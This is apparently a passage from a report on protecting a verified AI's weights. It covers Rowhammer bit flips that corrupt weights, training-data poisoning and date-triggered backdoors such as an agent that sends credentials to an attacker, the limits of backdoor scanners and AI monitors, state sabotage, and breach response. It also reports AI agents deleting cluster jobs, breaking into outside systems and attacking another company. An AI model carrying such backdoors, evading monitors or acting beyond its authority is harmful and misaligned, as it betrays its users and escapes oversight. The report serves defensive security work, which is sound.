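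$$\left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right) \times 2^{\,e-15}.$$

A weight of 0.5 has $f = 0$ and $e = 14$, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Suppose a neuron multiplies this weight by an input of 0.2 and adds other terms that come to 1. The neuron's total rises from 1.1 to about 6,555, and the error passes to every later layer. If the bit flips an hour after loading, the file on disk is unchanged and the fingerprint taken at loading still matches.

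In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that an attacker can cause such a flip on purpose. They carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, flipping bits by rapidly reading nearby memory. They found only eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they attacked. They then placed the weights of five image-recognition models on four of those bits in turn. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit. The table shows the worst result for one of them, after 50 attempts per model that took about half an hour.

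| Model | Correct answers before | After one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These models choose among 1,000 categories, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. On average, eight attempts destroyed almost all of a model's accuracy. The two flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

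The attack worked only if the attacker could run programs on the same card as the victim and the card's error-correcting memory was off. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, in this case probably one byte for every 16. It corrects any single wrong bit in such a group and detects any two, but three can pass as valid data. In 2025 it was enough to stop the attack. On the A6000 it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10%, which is a small loss for a verified AI.

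NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence against attacks that flip bits in GPU memory through repeated reads. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out when the memory chip refreshes threatened rows and concentrated their reads between refreshes. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards. They counted 387 places where two bits flipped together and two where three did. With error correction on, the A6000 hit an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until somebody reset it. The researchers also used multiple flips to take full control of the host computer.

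A well-run weight enclave is a much harder target than a shared workstation. It runs only signed programs, so an attacker first has to get hostile code approved or find a flaw in approved code. Leading accelerators also use a different kind of memory, HBM, and neither study flipped any bits in the HBM cards it tested. But those cards may be more resistant rather than immune, and attacks on this type of hardware improved several-thousandfold in about a year.

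Wrecking a model also attracts attention, so a careful attacker would prefer a few small changes. Lin and colleagues cite work that broke a language model's safety training with at most 25 chosen bit flips. The developer needs checks that continue while the model runs. One method is to divide the weights into small pieces, store a fingerprint of each, and continuously check the pieces in memory against their fingerprints. At 1 gigabyte a second, a checker would cover an accelerator's 80 gigabytes every 80 seconds, so an altered weight would go undetected for 40 seconds on average. Repeating a random sample of answers on another machine, as in the replay checks against theft, also catches changes to the program. Staff should watch the count of corrected memory errors, since a sudden rise may mean that somebody is hammering the memory.

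### Poison in the next update

All these checks compare the AI with an approved version, so they fail if that version is already compromised. This makes updates attractive to an attacker. A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an odd phrase. Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data.

Poisoning a model takes surprisingly little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents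 made up 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models, or 0.00016%.

Reading samples of the data won't reliably find so few documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set has about 260 million of them. A team that read a million at random would have only a 62% chance of seeing any of the 250, and it might not recognise one if it did.

The attack made models produce nonsense, which is easier to teach than loyalty to a foreign government, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that developers use to adjust a finished model. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training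 on clean text weakened another of their backdoors only slowly.

The developer of a verified AI has finished the main training, so an attacker is more likely to poison the fine-tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne think that developers vet this data less strictly because most of it comes from private sources, which usually only insiders can reach. Outsiders can tamper with it only if the developer trains on users' ratings, by rating the model favourably whenever it answers the way they want. Screening the examples may not be enough. In one experiment Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI reviewer given an exact description of how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

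Rerunning the old tests after an update can also miss a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. In the poisoned copy of each pair, the system date was in 2026 and the agent took one extra action, sending login credentials to the attacker. The two copies were otherwise identical, including the reply the user saw. A developer who tested this agent with a 2025 date, or who read only its replies, would have approved it. Tests after an update should vary the date and other conditions, and record all of the AI's actions as well as its replies.

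### How well can anyone find a backdoor?

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on detecting backdoors in AI models. Its final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two main methods. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast but works much less well on large models. *Trigger inversion*, which works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor, was more successful but needs far more computing. The report calls today's large language models an unsolved security problem because they accept so many possible inputs. The programme also found models with accidental backdoors, such as a learned association between cows and grassy backgrounds, so finding a backdoor doesn't prove there was an attack.

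Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The company's scanner uses three properties of poisoned models: their attention tends to focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the text, they can be induced to repeat parts of the data that poisoned them, and they often respond to an incomplete trigger. The scanner makes the model repeat memorised text, then tests suspicious fragments as possible triggers.

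*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and it doesn't examine an agent's stored notes. An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can also keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes.

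Other tools can reveal what a backdoor's trigger is about without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that misbehaved when a prompt began with a deployment tag. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

Mathematical results show that even better tools can't reliably detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses a digital signature scheme to build a backdoor that is triggered only by inputs containing a valid signature. Only the attacker can make these signatures, so finding such an input by testing would require breaking the signature scheme. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for a large class of networks. Honest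 and backdoored training produce almost the same probability distribution over these networks' weights, so even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart.

Both results show why a clean scan can't prove that a model hasn't been tampered with. They assume that the attacker controls the training, so neither shows that an attacker could achieve the same with a leading language model through a few hundred documents. A proof that covers every permitted input would be much stronger than a scan, because it rules out forbidden behaviour whatever the trigger is. Each update is riskier for a developer whose AI is verified by tests alone.

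### What to verify again

| What changes | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, even after brief retraining | The whole verification and a search for backdoors |
| Number of bits per weight | The whole verification, unless the proof allows for the new rounding |
| Accelerators, drivers or the number of questions handled at once | Tests of the exact calculation on the new set-up |
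| Standing instructions, tools or stored notes | Tests with the new material, and the proof if it assumed the old |
| Software that guards keys or limits uploads | The proof of that software, but not of the AI |

The first row is by far the most expensive, which is a good reason to change the weights rarely. Suppose each retraining has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of adding a backdoor that nobody finds. Over five years, the chance of at least one such backdoor is 26% with monthly retraining and 2.5% with yearly retraining. Instead of retraining the AI to add new facts, the developer can supply them in documents that it consults. Those documents can mislead it too, but a bad document is easy to remove, whereas IARPA's programme found no dependable way to remove a backdoor from a model without risking damage to its other abilities.

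Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned data as malicious code and require an assessment before any update. They also want a record of which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that staff can screen old data again when the software improves. If the new screening finds poisoned data in an earlier update, the developer has to go back to the last version trained without it, so it should keep every verified version and be able to switch back within hours.

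### Attacks meant to stop the AI

An enemy who can't subvert the AI may try to stop it instead. Cutting power lines or damaging the cooling plant requires no access to the weights, and a hall full of accelerators overheats quickly without cooling. Generators and spare pumps help, provided that one fire or one intruder can't disable both the main equipment and the spares. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far protected zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression, and how to provide spares for encryptors that cut the connection when they fail, as a secure device should. An attacker could cut the connection by making these encryptors fail.

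Seizure differs from sabotage because the attacker wants the machines intact. Soldiers, police or a new owner could take the building while the weights are unencrypted in memory. Staff can prepare a command that erases the memory, leaving only encrypted disks, but a saboteur could use the same command. It should therefore require two people to run it and have no access to the backups.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will attack any rival AI project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, before it is finished, because a state that falls behind faces disaster whether its rival controls a vastly superior AI or loses control of it. The paper calls this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists.

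They describe attacks escalating from espionage to covert sabotage, such as altering weights or making GPUs fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They consider it impractical to harden a data centre against all of these, because nothing above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

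Under this argument, verification removes only half of a rival's motive for sabotage. A state that believed the proof would worry less about an AI out of control and more about one that reliably serves its enemy. Strong defences could make matters worse, because rival states might think a developer who follows the SL5 Standard to keep out thieves is preparing to win. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defence kept both superpowers vulnerable.

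Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a decisive advance in AI may be a new algorithm that they can't see, so a state might attack too late or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, doubted that mutual sabotage would work, partly because nobody has agreed on the threshold for an attack. Sabotage may also only delay a project while the victim looks for a way to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these objections and proposed clear thresholds, inspections and remote sites, but their proposals need cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

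The critics have the better case on stability, but Hendrycks and colleagues are hard to refute on the physical danger, because a state doesn't need a stable doctrine to fire a missile. Banerjee and Aarne think state sabotage is unlikely at current levels of AI, but expect the risk to grow as AI becomes central to weapons. A verified general AI would be well past that point. No company can deter a state by itself, and the experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority.

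Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, when destroying one data centre can destroy months of training. But once the AI is finished, its weights fit on a portable drive, and an attacker has to destroy every copy or enough accelerators to make the copies useless.

### Backups that thieves can also find

Backups are therefore the best protection against being wiped out, but every copy is one more thing to steal. Splitting the decryption key into shares lets a developer store encrypted copies widely without adding much risk. However, an encrypted copy can't take over until somebody brings the key shares together, loads the weights onto suitable accelerators and tests the result, which could take days. A standby site that already runs the AI can take over in seconds, but it holds unencrypted weights and has its own technicians and entrances, so it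 needs the same defences as the main site.

A sensible compromise is to keep several encrypted copies in different regions, plus one small standby site for the most urgent work. The sites shouldn't share a power grid, a supplier or an administrator. Placing one abroad protects against a disaster or a seizure at home, but gives a second government the chance to seize it.

Copies also have to be safe from changes at the main site. If the backup system automatically overwrites old files with new ones, an intruder's changes to the weights will soon reach the backups too. At least one copy should be made on the day of verification, on a medium that nobody can overwrite, and staff should check its fingerprint against the one on paper before using it.

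The developer should rehearse a recovery at least once a year, because a backup often lacks something needed to restore it, such as an old driver or the one person who remembers a procedure. Rehearsing with the real weights puts them at risk, since they are decrypted in an unfamiliar place with many people around. Most rehearsals can instead use a worthless model of the same size, with its own keys, and still reveal nearly everything that would go wrong.

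## Judging the defences and acting on a suspected breach

A rehearsal can show that a developer is able to restore its AI, but not whether its defences would keep an intruder out. The developer can use five kinds of evidence to judge the defences.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | The required controls exist and staff follow them | Threats the standard leaves out, controls that have silently stopped working |
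| Attack exercise | A definite way in | Anything the testers lacked the time, skill or permission to try |
| Design review | Weaknesses in the plan, such as reliance on one barrier | Differences between the plan and the real site |
| Proof | A component never breaks a stated rule | A wrong specification, faulty hardware, everything around the component |
| Incident record | Attacks that worked or nearly did | Attacks nobody noticed |

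### What audits, exercises and reviews miss

Auditors compare a company's controls with a published standard, commonly SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a security programme broadly aligned with both standards, with additions for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation found that standards of this kind don't protect a model's checkpoints well enough, so a company could pass an audit and still leave copies of its weights exposed.

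An audit can also miss a control that has stopped working. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from the outside firms whose workers rate Claude's answers. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second risk report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so an auditor who read that log would have found no violations.

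Attack exercises produce stronger evidence. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Their success proves that the company's systems could be breached, but not that an attacker could reach its model weights.

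An exercise in which the attack fails is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that watches for harmful actions by its internal coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and all five attacks that staff had made by editing real records. But five out of five is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 55%. The staff also didn't keep adjusting their attacks until one got past the monitor, as a real attacker would. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring after attacking it for three weeks in early 2026, while RAND's OC5 attacker has a thousand people and several years.

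The developer learns most from an exercise if the testers begin with advantages that a state might acquire, such as the design documents and an ordinary employee's login. They could then try to get a worthless file the size of the weights out of the enclave. This tests the whole theft, and the developer finds out which barrier stopped them or how long its staff took to notice.

A design review can find weaknesses that exercises may miss. Claude models broke into real organisations during security tests after a mistaken setting in another company's test environment connected them to the internet. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of that environment. A reviewer could have seen this reliance in the plans, though not the mistaken setting.

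Proofs give the strongest assurance, though they cover the smallest part of the defences. The protocols between partitions in RAND's secure inference data centre would be proved correct, but those proofs would not cover the guards or a technician's laptop.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted are not exceptions, because people who had legitimately received those files passed them on. The finding still appears to hold a year later, as press accounts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's weaknesses in December 2026 describe no confirmed theft.

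How reassuring this is depends on how likely a developer would be to notice. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone would steal the weights this year, and the developer would detect a theft with probability $d$. If the year ends without an alarm, the chance that a theft took place anyway is

$$\frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d)+0.8}.$$

| Chance of detecting a theft | Chance that one happened, given no alarm |
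|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

With poor detection, a quiet year barely changes the estimate. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 suggest that detection is often poor, since in three cases something other than its monitoring raised the alarm:

- A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The way in stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped the company off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors didn't reach the weights.
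- An AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. No monitor covered the agent, and staff found out because of the deletions.
- Anthropic learned that its models had broken into outside systems only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, which prompted Anthropic to search its records.

Some of the monitoring also covers very little traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in a category of traffic where its AI monitor reads only 0.2%. A monitor that reads 0.2% of messages and recognises 91% of the attacks it reads would catch a one-message attack 0.18% of the time, and an attack spread over 100 messages about 17% of the time.

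Companies that publish less may have just as many failures. A theft of weights should be harder to notice than any of these incidents, because it leaves the original in place. Even a deliberate search may miss some incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three break-ins. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth.

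### How the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, the level meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders. Reuters could not verify the account, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

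According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, because an outside reviewer can't see secret defences or hidden weaknesses. The true level could therefore be higher or lower than RAND assessed.

Anthropic's own documents support a rating in this region. Its standard for protecting capable models, ASL-3, explicitly leaves out three kinds of attacker, which Anthropic listed in February:

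- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new attack methods or a recruited insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with new chains of zero-days, out of scope. It also says that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

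The exclusion of insiders matters for the dispute over the rating because RAND's SL3 covers them. ASL-3's published scope therefore falls short of SL3 in this respect, regardless of what RAND's reviewers could see. Until May 2025, the exclusion was narrower and applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the change log for Anthropic's safety policy.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including upload limits, two-person approval, a ban on unapproved software and a fresh login every hour for privileged accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and doesn't say which. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it means readers can't tell whether, for example, the upload limit covers every route out.

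The company has made some useful changes since April. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also expects the weights to become harder to protect. Its computing is spreading across providers with uneven security, attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences, and every restriction on customers makes the weights more attractive to steal.

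Less is public about the other companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes physical and staff security at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures help against spies, who are a real threat. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs. But outsiders can't tell from the measures at OpenAI and Meta how well either company guards its weights.

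Google DeepMind's written policy is more specific. Its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. But it presented this as advice for the whole field, and noted that one company's precautions achieve much less if other companies don't take them.

The SL5 Task Force's reasoning implies that the developer of a verified general AI needs SL5. If the newspaper's account is right, two of the leading companies are at least two levels below that.

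### Who could require better

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

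*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Standards for the controls and reviews by the companies' boards will follow in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

People in the auditing business see a further problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the Accord's treatment of independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor wants rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that sell audits and would gain from stricter rules, but they are right about the incentive, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient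 one.

RAND is preparing a standard for SL3, which would give auditors something definite to check. A programme from NIST (2026) lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre at a July workshop. SL3 would be only a minimum for a verified AI, but a company that can't pass an SL3 audit is unlikely to manage SL5.

Somebody would still have to make companies follow the standard, and RAND describes four possible arrangements. The government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or authorise only compliant developers to sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify its members. Companies could also regulate themselves, with the government helping with standards, intelligence and expertise.

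Federal purchasing is probably the easiest of these to introduce, but it can't influence a developer that keeps its best AI for internal use, which is the case the SL5 Task Force worries about most. A consortium can't compel a company that declines to join. Only government enforcement can compel an unwilling developer. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a phased standard, which governments could also write into export rules. Companies could use it to show insurers and investors how secure they are, which might at least make weak security expensive.

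Even government rules don't guarantee security. On the day of the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI tool to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies need to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of AI models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

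Anthropic used to promise enough safeguards to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It moved away from this in the third version of its policy, arguing that the overall risk depends on several developers and that one company can't solve a collective problem alone.

That argument has some force for dangers that any developer's model could create, but it is much weaker for theft. A thief wants the best model, and a rival's poor security doesn't make the leader's weights any harder to steal. The real difficulty, as Nevo described, is that whoever pays for strong security first falls behind. A rule that applied to all American developers would remove their fear of falling behind one another, but not their fear of falling behind foreign companies.

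Giving reviewers better access would cost far less than constructing new buildings. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on the day of the Financial Times report that independent evaluators should have access to developers' internal systems. If Anthropic gave security reviewers that access too, it would answer its own objection to RAND's assessment.

### The first three days

Suppose a verified AI has one terabyte of 16-bit weights in an enclave that can send out at most 1 megabit per second. A monitor reports that for two days one server has been sending 0.8 megabits per second more than its answers can account for.

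At most 17 gigabytes have left. If the thief compressed the weights fourteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, a full copy would be about 71 gigabytes, and the thief could have a quarter of it. Each further hour would give the thief another 0.5% of the copy. At 1 gigabit per second, the whole compressed copy would have left in under ten minutes, before any of the staff woke up.

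| Time since the alarm | What to do | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Cut outgoing traffic at the hardware limiter | Using a software switch that the intruder may control |
| First hour | Gather the response team, copy memory and logs | Switching the servers off, or discussing the breach by company email |
| 1 to 12 hours | Find out what the intruder reached, inform the authorities | Waiting until everything is certain |
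| 12 to 24 hours | Rebuild machines from signed programs, then replace keys | Replacing keys while the intruder can still read them |
| 24 to 72 hours | Check the weights, test the AI, reconnect in stages | Letting a suspect machine check itself |

Whoever is on duty should be able to cut all outgoing traffic without asking a manager. If a false alarm costs $10 million in lost service and a theft would cost $10 billion (both figures are invented), cutting the traffic is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents a theft exceeds 0.1%. But it also stops the AI's answers. If hospitals or power grids depend on those answers, the standby site has to take over, after staff quickly check that the same intruder isn't there too.

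**Preserving evidence.** Some malicious programs exist only in a machine's working memory and vanish when the power goes off, so staff should isolate the servers but leave them running until they have copied the memory. That copy includes the model's unencrypted weights, so it has to stay in the enclave, and outside investigators have to examine it there. Staff should store logs on a medium that nobody can overwrite. If the intruder is already destroying data, staff may have to cut the power and lose some evidence.

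AI can help investigate a suspected breach by reading logs much faster than people can, but the developer has to arrange this beforehand. When OpenAI's AI agents attacked the American company Hugging Face in 2026, a US company's model had too many guardrails to help the defenders, so they turned to a Chinese model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A developer should test a model on this work and keep it on separate machines. The verified AI is a poor choice because the intruder may control its servers.

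**Informing the authorities.** A suspected theft of weights justifies calling the authorities on the first day, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. An intelligence agency may recognise the attacker's methods, and the same people may be attacking other developers. When Anthropic discovered in 2025 that hackers were using Claude in a large espionage campaign, it banned accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities during its ten-day investigation. Early disclosure also helps others know where to look, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic.

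**Replacing keys.** Staff should generate new keys on a clean machine, starting with the signing keys. New keys don't protect files a thief has already copied, so if the old key to the weights may have leaked, the developer has to treat every missing encrypted copy as stolen.

**Checking the weights.** Staff should use a clean machine to check the stored weights file against the fingerprint on paper, which takes about 17 minutes for a terabyte at 1 gigabyte a second. If the two match, the developer doesn't have to verify the model again, but must reload it on every server, because the copies in memory may differ from the file. If they don't match, staff should restore the copy made on the day of verification. They should check the programs and standing instructions the same way. They should also regenerate a sample of the AI's recent answers on clean machines and warn anyone who relied on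 an answer that was altered.

A faster response shortens only the part of a breach that follows its detection. Anthropic shut out the contractors within 90 minutes of learning about them, but by then they had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Halving the response time would have shortened that access by at most 45 minutes, whereas a daily check that detected the misuse would have prevented nearly all of it.

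### When the weights are already gone

A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way a company can cancel a stolen password, because the weights run without a password or any connection to their owner. The thief can store copies in several countries, and nobody can prove that all of them have been deleted. A court order helps only if the people holding the copies obey it, and a thief who is paid to delete the weights may keep a copy anyway. The developer can release a better model, but the stolen one will still work as well as before.

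A thief needs computing power to run the stolen weights. A terabyte of weights fills 13 accelerators, which would cost $390,000 at an illustrative $30,000 each. If those accelerators together produce 1,000 tokens a second across all their tasks, and the AI needs 2 million tokens to do a skilled person's work for a day, they could do the work of 43 people.

| Accelerators | Cost | Equivalent skilled workers |
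|---|---|---|
| 13 | $390,000 | 43 |
| 1,300 | $39 million | 4,300 |
| 30,000 | $900 million | 100,000 |

A criminal gang could afford the chips in the first row, perhaps by renting them, but only a large company or a state could obtain those in the last. Export controls on chips and checks on cloud customers can therefore limit how much work a stolen AI does, and a state that already has the chips gains far more from a theft than a gang does.

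These limits do little to prevent harms that take few tokens to cause. A Linux exploit already costs about $1,280, and 43 experts working without rest could plan many attacks in a month. A thief can also save computing power by compressing the model and accepting slightly worse answers.

The developer's best advantage after a theft is that it probably has many more accelerators than the thief, already running. It should tell governments and other companies what the stolen AI can do, and use its own copy to find and fix the flaws the thief is likely to look for. The first weeks matter most because the thief may still be assembling machines and repairing a compressed copy.
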